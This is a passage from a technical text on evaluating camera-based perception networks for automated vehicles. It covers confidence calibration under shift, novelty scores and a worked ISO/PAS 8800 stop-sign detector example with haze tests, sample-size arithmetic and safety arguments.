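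Segmentation avoids the problem of missing confidences, since every pixel has one. But neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so an image with two million pixels provides far fewer than two million independent checks. Errors in confidence are also concentrated in certain places, including the edges of objects (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*). Averaging over all the pixels in a street scene can hide these errors, because road and sky fill so much of the image.

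### Scores for ranking and novelty

The usual ranking score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct detections have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct detection has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

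Another common score is the share of wrong predictions that pass a confidence cut-off set to keep 95% of the right ones. Lower is better, and a random ranking would let 95% of the wrong predictions through. This score is easier to use in a safety argument because it describes what would happen at one cut-off.

Neither score depends on the actual confidence values, only on their order. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration and leave the AUROC unchanged.

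For novelty detection, the tester compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, such as the stray animals and road debris in corner-case sets. The AUROC is now the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Three kinds of novelty score are common:

- one minus the highest class probability
- the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes
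- the distance between the input's features, the network's internal description of it, and the features of the training examples

The first two rely on the same probabilities that may be wrong. Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), can be highly confident on inputs far from its training data. Far enough from that data, the class scores change linearly as the input moves further away. The top class's lead over the others therefore normally keeps growing, and the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, pushes the confidence towards 1. A real camera image cannot move away indefinitely because pixel values are bounded, but the proof means we cannot assume in general that confidence will fall on strange inputs.

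Feature distance does not use these probabilities. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) fits a density model to the internal features of correctly detected objects in the training data. An object counts as unfamiliar if its features fall in a sparse region. As the test images were made brighter, the features moved into sparser regions, as they should.

A novelty score with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms on the road. Suppose a score flags 95% of unfamiliar objects and 5% of familiar ones, and one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 objects, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 of the familiar ones, so only about one flag in 54 is correct.

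A novel input also does not always cause an error. A detector may correctly find a pedestrian in a carnival costume it has never encountered, and low confidence would then be a calibration error. For known classes, confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. If an object fits none of the network's classes, every label is wrong, so the network should not assign any label with high confidence. Evaluators using a corner-case set should report results for unusual examples of known classes separately from results for objects outside those classes.

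### Why recalibration may not carry over

Guo and colleagues (2017) found that the deep image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident, and that a very simple correction removed most of the error. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z / T)

With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. The developer chooses the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a step function that never decreases and converts the network's confidence into the accuracy observed at that level.

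Ovadia and colleagues (2019) then tested such methods on corrupted images. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption got stronger, and a correction fitted on clean images became much less effective.

In the fog example, every detection has a confidence of 0.9, but the right value is 0.9 in clear weather and 0.6 in fog. A correction that uses only the confidence has to give both groups the same corrected value. If it is fitted on clear images, it leaves the confidence at 0.9 and the gap in fog at 0.30. If it is fitted on foggy images, it lowers the confidence to 0.6 and creates a gap of 0.30 in clear weather. If it is fitted on the mixture, it lowers the confidence only to 0.885, which leaves a gap of 0.285 in fog.

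Recalibrating a network in one condition also helps in another when both need roughly the same correction. Kuzucu and colleagues measured similar calibration errors on clear Cityscapes images (20.3%) and in simulated fog (18.5%). Isotonic regression fitted on separate clear images cut these errors to 9.0% and 10.0%. They also tested a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs. Fitting the correction on a different photo collection raised the detector's error on COCO from 12.8% to 14.2%, whereas fitting it on COCO reduced the error to 1.3%.

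The team needs labelled images of fog to fit a confidence correction for fog. *Generalization Under Scrutiny (2026)*, a survey of detectors in new domains, describes recalibration as difficult without such labels. The vehicle would also have to recognise fog before it could apply the right correction.

Recalibration can change the predictions themselves. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, but Kirscher and colleagues found that more flexible methods sometimes do, and that this can make a segmentation map less accurate. A team should therefore measure accuracy again after recalibrating.

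### Measurements on newer networks

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of PETR, a detector that uses six cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. They fitted several calibration corrections on clean images from nuScenes and tested them on other clean images and on artificially corrupted ones. In a separate experiment, they trained and recalibrated the detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore.

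| Correction | Clean images | Corrupted images | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9% | 12.3% | – |
| One temperature per class | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| The same with feature density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

They write that, under corruption, the standard methods give calibration close to that of the uncorrected detector. Their figures support this for a single temperature but not for the class-by-class corrections. Isotonic regression reduced calibration error by about 5.6 percentage points on both clean and corrupted images. It corrected the error present in the data it was fitted to, but not the extra error due to corruption, which stayed between 4.3 and 5.0 points in every row.

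Feature density, which adds information about how familiar each object is, helped noticeably in Singapore but only slightly on corrupted images. Averaging several separately trained networks, which had held up best in the 2019 study of classifiers, did not help this detector. Six networks averaged together had a calibration error of 9.1% on clean images, slightly worse than a single network. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the six networks' boxes, because it tends to lump neighbouring objects together.

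Changes in confidence also make the cut-off for accepting detections less reliable. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose a cut-off for the detector YOLOv8x so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. With the same cut-off, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate night-time cut-offs brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

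The false alarms suggest a ranking problem as well as a calibration problem. If darkness had lowered the confidence of real objects but left false alarms far below them, a lower cut-off would have recovered the objects with few extra false alarms. Recalibration that keeps the detections in the same order cannot fix the ranking. The detector was trained on everyday photographs, with no further training on driving images, so one trained for driving might do better.

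In the earlier comparison by Sun and colleagues, calibration error for segmentation rose sharply in simulated rain but fell slightly in real rain. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined segmentation networks adapted to a new domain with unlabelled images. Adaptation made the networks much more accurate in that domain, but their calibration did not improve to match. A team that adapts a network to night driving therefore has to test its confidence at night again, even if its accuracy has recovered.

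Large pretrained models can be underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks described in earlier work. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt, for example, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). As image corruption got stronger, calibration error rose for the older networks and fell for the recent ones.

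Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But under heavy corruption, it increased the calibration error of EVA, another recent network, by 0.018 at the fourth of five strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth. Temperature scaling had raised EVA's confidence to match its high accuracy on clean images, and the confidence stayed too high when accuracy fell.

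These results may not hold for driving networks, which developers usually fine-tune on their own images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned recent and older classifiers on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose in all of them as the images became more corrupted. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP (2025)* reports that fine-tuning CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, generally raises accuracy but usually makes the model overconfident. A team should measure the calibration of the network that will go into the vehicle, after all its training.

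### Using changes in the output as a measure of uncertainty

A program can also estimate uncertainty by altering the image and measuring how much the output changes. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) alters the hue, saturation and brightness of each detected object and runs the detector again on every version. The uncertainty score is the variance of the confidence and of the box position across the versions. As in an invariance set, the reasoning is that colour should not matter, so a detection that depends on it is suspect.

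They tested the method with YOLOv8 on 1,484 street images containing pedestrians, vehicles, barriers and cones. The average variance in confidence was about four times as high for false detections as for true ones.

| Confidence cut-off | Variance filter | True detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | No | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 3,719 | 685 |

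At a cut-off of 0.25, the filter kept 95% of the true detections and removed 32% of the false ones. In terms of the ranking score above, 68% of the false detections still passed, which is better than chance but far from good. The result in the last row is more impressive. With a very low cut-off and the filter, the detector had 370 more true detections and 253 fewer false ones than with the ordinary cut-off alone, so on these images the variance contained information that the confidence score did not.

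The gain may be smaller on new images, because Sahu and colleagues appear to have tuned the method's settings on the test images. They do not report calibration error. A variance is not a probability, so a team would have to check detections against labels to learn how often those with a given variance are wrong. The method ran at five images per second on their hardware, which is slow for a moving vehicle.

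It also has limitations. If a detector mistakes a pedestrian on a poster for a real one whatever the colour, the variance is low and the error goes undetected. An object that the detector never reports has no variance to measure. For stop signs and traffic lights, colour is part of the evidence, so confidence should fall when a red sign is repainted blue.

### Stable but overconfident, fragile but calibrated

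The poster shows that brittleness and unreliable confidence are separate weaknesses. Two hypothetical networks, tested on sharp and blurred copies of the same images, illustrate the difference.

| | Accuracy, sharp | Confidence, sharp | Accuracy, blurred | Confidence, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 70% | 0.95 | 70% | 0.95 |
| Network B | 95% | 0.95 | 60% | 0.60 |

If network A gives the same answer to both copies every time, its flip rate is zero and it would pass a brittleness test, even though it is overconfident by 0.25 on both. Network B is brittle, since blur lowers its accuracy by 35 percentage points, but it would pass a calibration test because its average confidence falls by the same amount.

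Real networks show some of both patterns. The recent classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested resemble network B because they lost accuracy under corruption while their calibration error shrank. But they were underconfident to begin with, so part of the improvement came from two errors cancelling out.

The closest evidence for network A comes from satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* compared 15 pretrained networks on clear and artificially clouded images. Networks whose internal features changed least under cloud tended to lose more calibration (rank correlation 0.52), possibly because features that barely react to cloud leave confidence high even when the cloud hides the relevant details. The sample is small, and the study measured stability in the features, not in the final answers, so the result is only a reason to test driving networks for the same pattern.

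Lane describes a proposal to link the two properties by requiring a network's confidence to equal the share of slightly altered copies of an image that receive the same answer. Network A would score well by this standard because its answer never changes and its confidence is close to 1, even though 30% of its answers are wrong. Testers should therefore use consistency only in addition to a comparison with labels.

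Which network is safer depends on the rest of the vehicle. Network B's low confidence helps only if the planner responds to it, for instance by slowing down in time. Network A gives the planner no warning in any weather.

### What each match establishes

| Question | Test set | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is confidence calibrated in normal driving? | Held-out | Confidence matches precision on average, at the chosen cut-off | Rare conditions and missed objects |
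| Does calibration survive a disturbance? | Perturbation | The gap stays within a limit for the named disturbance and strengths | Real weather and untested strengths |
| Does calibration survive a new condition? | Controlled-shift | The gap stays within a limit in that condition | Other conditions and combinations |
| Do errors get lower confidence? | Held-out and shifted, scored separately | A cut-off can remove many errors at a known cost in right answers | Whether the confidence values are accurate as probabilities |
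| Does confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs? | Corner-case, with familiar images for comparison | The score separates these objects from familiar ones | Other kinds of object and the false alarm rate on the road |

The held-out result is a rate claim, but the perturbation and controlled-shift results are effect claims, so the tester should report the calibration gap both before and after the change. Suppose a network has a gap of 0.12 in fog. If its gap in clear weather is 0.10, ordinary recalibration might remove most of the error in both conditions. If its gap in clear weather is 0.01, most of the error comes from the fog, and a correction fitted on clear images will probably not reduce it.

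A corner-case set can also show that the network can make dangerous errors with high confidence. If the network labels a fallen tree as road with a confidence of 0.95, that single image is enough to prove that engineers cannot treat a confidence above 0.9 as sufficient reason to ignore the radar.

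## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a stop-sign detector

After measuring a network's accuracy, brittleness and confidence, a team still has to decide whether the results justify putting it in a vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through this decision for a stop-sign detector. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the example to show how developers can apply a new specification for AI in road vehicles. Hawkins describes it as a single pass through a process that a real team would repeat, so it does not justify releasing an actual car. The example covers every step from requirement to test result, and readers can check whether each step follows from the one before.

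### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of testing

The specification is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the specification adapts and extends the two older standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on intended functionality, to cover AI.

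According to Hawkins's summary, developers must test every AI component that can run on its own, and then the integrated system. They derive test cases by established methods, such as analysing the requirements, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. Each test case for a component needs pass/fail criteria. The test cases must "adequately" verify the safety requirements within the specified range of inputs, and the manufacturer has to argue what counts as adequate.

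Pass/fail criteria are awkward to apply when a detector's requirement is an mAP score, because the score is an average that can't be judged on a single image. Each test case then has to be a group of images, such as all those with heavy fog. A team could instead set a criterion for each sign, for example that the network must report it before the vehicle is within 45 metres.

### From missed signs to a score of 0.90

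Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, which a safety analysis of the whole vehicle has to supply. The example doesn't state the number. Together with assumptions about speed, braking and frame rate, it leads to three requirements for the network:

- It detects stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
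- Where there is no stop sign, it correctly reports none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames per second, an error rate of 1% would produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle depends on later software to discard isolated detections.

Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with one score. The mAP for detecting stop signs must be at least 0.90 throughout the stated ranges of six features.

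| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee the 95% detection rate in the first requirement. Suppose detector A finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms and never reports the other 10%, however low the confidence cut-off. The area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows. Detector B also scores 0.90, but it finds every sign, and one in ten of its reports is false at every cut-off. Hawkins acknowledges that a team must show that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, but the example doesn't show this.

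The 95% requirement is also incomplete because it counts frames, while the vehicle has to stop at each sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 58 frames. Over 100 signs, that makes 5,800 frames, of which the network may miss 290. If the misses are spread evenly, each sign loses about three frames and the vehicle stops every time. But the network would also meet the requirement if all 290 misses fell on the same five signs, and the vehicle would then drive through five junctions without stopping.

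A good overlap score doesn't guarantee that the detector meets the position requirement either. A sign 0.8 metres wide, seen from 80 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 10 pixels wide in the image. A predicted box measuring 9 by 9 pixels inside the true box has an IoU of 0.81, well above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a correct detection. But if the vehicle estimates distance from the width of the box, it will place the sign 89 metres away, an error of 9 metres. A vehicle that gets the distance from a map or a laser scanner would avoid this problem.

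### The verification set and the haze result

The development data in the example are about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign. Developers set aside a fifth of each class to choose among candidate networks. For the final check, people who had no part in development build a separate verification set, a good safeguard against leakage.

This set contains extra images at the extremes of the six features. It also includes combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Where no real photograph shows the required conditions, the team alters an existing one. These additions help find failures, but because of them, the average score on the set does not estimate performance on the road.

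Hawkins reports that the chosen network, "Model 3b", keeps its mAP at 0.9 or above up to a haze strength of 0.5. The example gives no results for rain, glare, lighting, hidden signs or damage.

The haze test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes every pixel x of the image with a single haze colour C:

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

The image is unchanged at a strength ε of 0 and is a solid block of colour at 1. For each image, a program searches for the strength at which the network's answer becomes wrong, repeatedly halving the range of possible strengths until it is very narrow.

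Paterson and colleagues tested six networks, one of which they also call Model 3B. That network sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into seven speed limits. It doesn't locate signs, it has no class for stop signs, and it is scored on accuracy, not mAP. Hawkins describes a YOLO detector and doesn't say whether the two models are related. If the published curve comes from the speed-limit classifier, the example contains no measurement of stop-sign detection in haze.

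Their results also show how a classifier can appear more robust than it is. Accuracy for one of the seven speed limits hardly fell in haze, because the two most accurate networks predicted that limit even for an image of solid colour.

### Haze strength and visibility in fog

A haze strength of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular fog, because the uniform mix fades a sign and the hills behind it equally. The contrast formula from the earlier fog tests gives the haze strength that matches fog of density β for an object at distance d:

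ε = 1 − e^(−βd)

The table converts visibility (about 3/β) into haze strength at three distances. The first three rows use the fog densities from *SynFog* (2024), a set of synthetic foggy images.

| Visibility | Sign at 80 m | Sign at 40 m | Sign at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 300 m | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 150 m | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 75 m | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

For a sign 80 metres away, a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 kilometre (*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, 2019), so at the required distance the result covers only lighter fog.

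When visibility is 150 metres, the haze between the car and a sign falls within the tested strength only once the car is about 35 metres away. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds to recognise the sign. The network might well detect the sign earlier, but the test doesn't show it.

A better test would add fog according to the distance of each object. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) did this for the Cityscapes street scenes, producing five versions, each with a fixed visibility. The method requires the distance to everything in the image, and *SynFog* warns that errors in outdoor distance data leave holes and abrupt edges in the fog. To show whether the detector meets the requirement, the team would also have to replace "low", "medium" and "high" fog with visibilities in metres.

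### The comparison with a competent driver

Hawkins writes that verification should show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The example cites no measurement of human drivers, so it doesn't establish how well a person can see at the haze strength of 0.5.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured such a baseline in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* by asking about 2,000 people to recognise cars in altered pictures. They scored the visible change in each picture on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the range in which people's performance held up. For artificial frost, this range ended at 0.84, so a network should not lose accuracy below that value either. The experiment covered eight kinds of alteration, including blur, contrast and noise, but not haze. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption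 Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the work to 14 kinds and found that networks lag further behind people than earlier tests had suggested.

Recognising a car in a still picture is easier than noticing a stop sign while driving, so the team would need its own experiment. *Laser and LIDAR in a System for Visibility Distance Estimation* had observers read an eye chart through artificial fog of measured density, which is closer to the right conditions. In the densest fog, 18 of 20 people could not make out any symbols for the first ten minutes. A team could put a stop sign in place of the chart, record the scene with the vehicle's camera, and run the network on the recordings.

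Even then, a comparison of eyesight would leave out that competent drivers slow down in fog. In a simulator experiment with ten people, *Foggy perception slows us down* found that average speed fell from 67.9 km/h in clear conditions to 53.1 km/h in fog. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so these drivers needed 39% less road to stop. A vehicle that doesn't slow down would be more dangerous, even if its network detected a sign as early as they do.

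### 1,728 combinations of conditions

The six features have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires data for each "viable" combination, which excludes impossible ones, but doesn't report how many combinations the data cover.

Software engineers have long faced the same problem with programs that have many settings. In combinatorial testing, they cover every combination of a few settings instead of every full combination. The most common version is pairwise testing, in which every pair of levels from two different features appears in at least one test.

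An image with medium rain, high fog, no glare, dark surroundings and an undamaged sign that is 10% hidden covers 15 pairs of levels, such as medium rain with high fog. The six features have 183 pairs in all. Sixteen of these combine a rain level with a fog level, and an image can show only one of those 16, so a pairwise set needs at least 16 images.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied combinatorial testing to a scene of a child crossing the road at a junction. They described the scene with ten features, such as time of day, haze and the child's contrast with the background. The values of these features can be combined in 9,216 ways. A program covered every pair of feature values with 21 tests and every triple with 73.

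It also showed where existing data fell short. The team's eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and 15 more were enough to cover the rest. Choosing tests at random worked less well, since 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs on average and 50 still missed about three. Recording whatever appears during ordinary driving would probably require far more images, because some real conditions are rarer than others.

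The argument for stopping at pairs comes from ordinary software, where most faults involve only one or two settings. Gladisch and colleagues cite this experience but don't test whether it holds for neural networks. It may not, because a network that copes with any two of fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign may still fail when all three occur together. A set of 16 images contains at most 320 of the 847 possible triples of levels, so it would miss more than 60% of them. Hawkins's hand-picked images of hidden signs in fog and low light are a sensible supplement.

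Coverage also depends on which features are listed. The table omits the distance to the sign, the background behind it and dirt on the lens, so a test set could cover all 1,728 combinations using only signs 20 metres away.

### How many images each claim needs

A pairwise set may have a single image for each combination it includes, which is enough to find a failure but far too little to limit a failure rate. If the network misses a share p of signs, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be 5% or less:

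n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a miss rate of 1%, n is 299. If the network misses one sign, the team needs 473 tests in total to support the same limit. To support the 1% limit separately for each of the 1,728 combinations, the team would need 299 × 1,728 = 516,672 images without a miss. Labelling them at five minutes per image would take about 43,000 hours.

The 95% requirement allows a miss rate of 5%, for which 59 images per combination are enough, or 101,952 in total. But because the test allows no misses, a network with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the requirement, would pass on 59 images only 30% of the time. Conversely, if the true rate were 1% in every combination, about 86 of the 1,728 would pass the test with 299 images by luck, and each would appear to have a rate below 1%.

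A team could instead take one random sample of 299 signs from everywhere the vehicle will drive. If the network missed none of them, the sample would support a 1% limit on the miss rate for the ODD as a whole, but the network might still fail every time in a combination of conditions that makes up 0.5% of encounters. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the ODD is divided into areas and those with the highest risk are tested most heavily. For stop signs, this would mean many images of dark, rainy junctions with fast crossing traffic and few of quiet streets at noon. The result depends on the risk estimates, which would also need evidence.

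### Video frames and second networks

Video seems to offer an easy way to reach half a million images, but frames of the same sign are far from independent. Statisticians describe their likeness with a correlation ρ, and estimate how many independent images the frames are worth:

Effective number = number of frames / (1 + (frames per sign − 1) × ρ)

For 5,800 frames of 100 signs and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent frames is 5,800 / 29.5, or about 197. If the detector has no misses, the team can put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the miss rate per frame, compared with 0.05% for 5,800 independent images.

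Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that little correlation remains once a car has driven 10 metres. This may be reasonable for traffic in general, but the same damaged sign can stay in view for 80 metres. It is safer to count each sign once, and to count repeated visits to the same junction as one sign.

The sample sizes become impractically large when the claim concerns deaths. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much data would directly prove that perception is safer than human driving, starting from at least 250 million kilometres driven per fatal accident in Germany. Even under their most favourable assumptions, the proof would require 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

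Engineers often hope to avoid testing on so many signs by adding a second network that looks for the same signs. Suppose the pair is allowed to miss one sign in 10,000. Testing the pair directly takes about 30,000 signs, with none missed by both networks. If their errors are independent, each network is allowed to miss one sign in 100, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. About 370 signs per network without a miss are then enough.

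But errors are rarely independent, since a sign that is hard for one network is often hard for the other. For small miss rates, the chance that both fail is:

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each network and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or simple photographs. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation most, while giving them different designs made little difference. With a correlation of 0.57, each stop-sign network could miss only about one sign in 5,700, and each would have to be tested on about 21,000 signs without a miss. Testing the networks separately would then take 30% fewer signs than testing the pair directly, instead of 99% fewer.

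These were simple networks with error rates of 9% to 34%, so the exact correlations may not apply to driving. More seriously, proving a very low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. A radar or a map of known stop signs would probably fail for different reasons than a camera, but the team would have to show this too.

### What a missed sign does to the vehicle

Most frames in which the detector misses a sign do no harm, so a score tied more closely to the vehicle's behaviour could make better use of the same images. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course and how soon a collision would happen. Recall then measures the share of the total weight that belongs to detected objects. Like most such scores, it suits road users better than signs, because the collision risk from missing a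 stop sign is at the junction. A stop sign's weight would therefore have to be based on the junction behind it.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors as the braking they would demand, which adapts more easily. If a car travelling at speed v must stop within a distance R and takes t seconds to react, it has to brake at:

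a = v² / (2(R − vt))

The table applies this to a stop sign, at 50 km/h and with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

| Distance at which the network first reports the sign | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 40 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 25 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 15 m | 8.9 m/s² |

A network that misses the stop sign in every frame until the car is 40 metres away has missed it for half the approach and falls far short of the 95% requirement, but the passengers would hardly notice. If the network first detects the sign at 15 metres, the car has to make an emergency stop. Kaul and colleagues take 10 m/s² as the physical limit for such a stop.

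Their measure for false detections adds up the speed a car would lose while the false object persists. In one recording, a nonexistent vehicle stayed in the object list for 19 seconds, long enough to slow the car by 26 km/h. A stop sign falsely detected for a single frame would barely slow the car. Across two public data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They recommend the measures for finding serious errors in recordings, but not as a substitute for driving tests.

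Some evidence suggests that scores of this kind predict accidents better than mAP. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a score that penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away. Its correlation with the collision rate in simulated driving was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mAP. The group that designed the score also ran the comparison, which concerned collisions with other vehicles.

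### Recorded images against simulated driving

Testers connect the network to a driving simulator to capture what happens after the car reacts, which none of these scores measures. For example, when the car slows after an early detection, the camera gets more frames of the sign.

Offline and online tests can give very different results. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared them for three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. Each network was tested on the same 90 scenarios twice, once offline on a fixed sequence of images and once online while driving. It passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

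| Network | Passed on images, failed driving | Failed on images, passed driving | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 63% |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 60% |

In almost every disagreement, the image test was too optimistic. In one scenario, the steering error never reached 1 degree, but the small errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre. The exact percentages depend on the two thresholds. A stop-sign detector doesn't steer, so its errors won't build up in this way, and a few missed frames may even matter less on the road than the score suggests.

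Newer results for complete planning systems are more encouraging. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a safety-oriented score on recorded data ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as a driving simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But eight systems is a small sample, and even an accurate ranking doesn't show that any of them is safe.

Simulated driving tests more than the network, so the cause of a failure is harder to find. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received the true positions of all objects in view. One handled 89.7% of the situations without a collision or other failure, and the other only 56.8%, so better detection could not have prevented the second planner's failures. A team should therefore run its stop-sign scenarios first with perfect detections, and then with the network's own.

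The results need to list each type of failure separately. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) separately counts missed braking, needless hard braking and preventable collisions over 155 simulated routes, each driven with three variations of traffic. For a stop-sign detector, the equivalent counts would be junctions crossed without stopping, stops where there is no sign, and collisions.

### Results in a safety argument

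Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to assemble their evidence into an assurance argument, which links a safety claim to the reasons and test results behind it. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that the network meets its safety requirements, and the haze result supports the part of the argument about robustness.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to automated driving. In this method, developers also write down "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The argument is finished only when no credible defeater remains. The stop-sign example has several defeaters, and each requires different evidence.

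| Defeater | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|
| A detector can score 0.90 and miss one sign in ten | Misses per sign, at the cut-off the vehicle uses |
| Haze of 0.5 may be thinner than the fog in the ODD | Fog graded by visibility, checked against recordings in real fog |
| Drivers may see signs that the network misses | Drivers and network tested on the same foggy approaches |
| Other conditions may cause failures | Results for the five remaining features and their combinations |
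| The development images come from another camera and country | Recordings from British roads with the vehicle's own camera |

With these questions open, the published evidence is not enough to accept the detector. It supports at most an effect claim, that uniform haze up to a strength of 0.5 leaves the average score at 0.9 or above on the verification images. Hawkins allows for this outcome and suggests that the team might collect more data, change the design or restrict the vehicle to driving below a certain level of fog. The last option may be the cheapest, but the vehicle then has to measure visibility and stop automated driving when the fog gets too thick. If it relies on the network's confidence for this, that confidence needs its own requirement and test.

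The thresholds come mostly from the manufacturer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) found that the standards of the time left the details of perception tests open. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects as evidence, but lets manufacturers argue what performance is acceptable. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping goes further by having an independent technical service choose the exact conditions of some tests.

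The threshold largely determines how much testing a team has to do. If a vehicle meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one in that distance, the team needs to test about 1,500 different signs without a miss. If the vehicle may miss only one in 100,000 miles, the team needs about 150,000. A manufacturer that sets its own limit therefore has a financial reason to prefer the looser one. A German government ethics commission proposed an outside standard, under which automated driving must at least do less harm than human drivers. To apply that standard here, someone would first have to measure how often people drive through stop signs.
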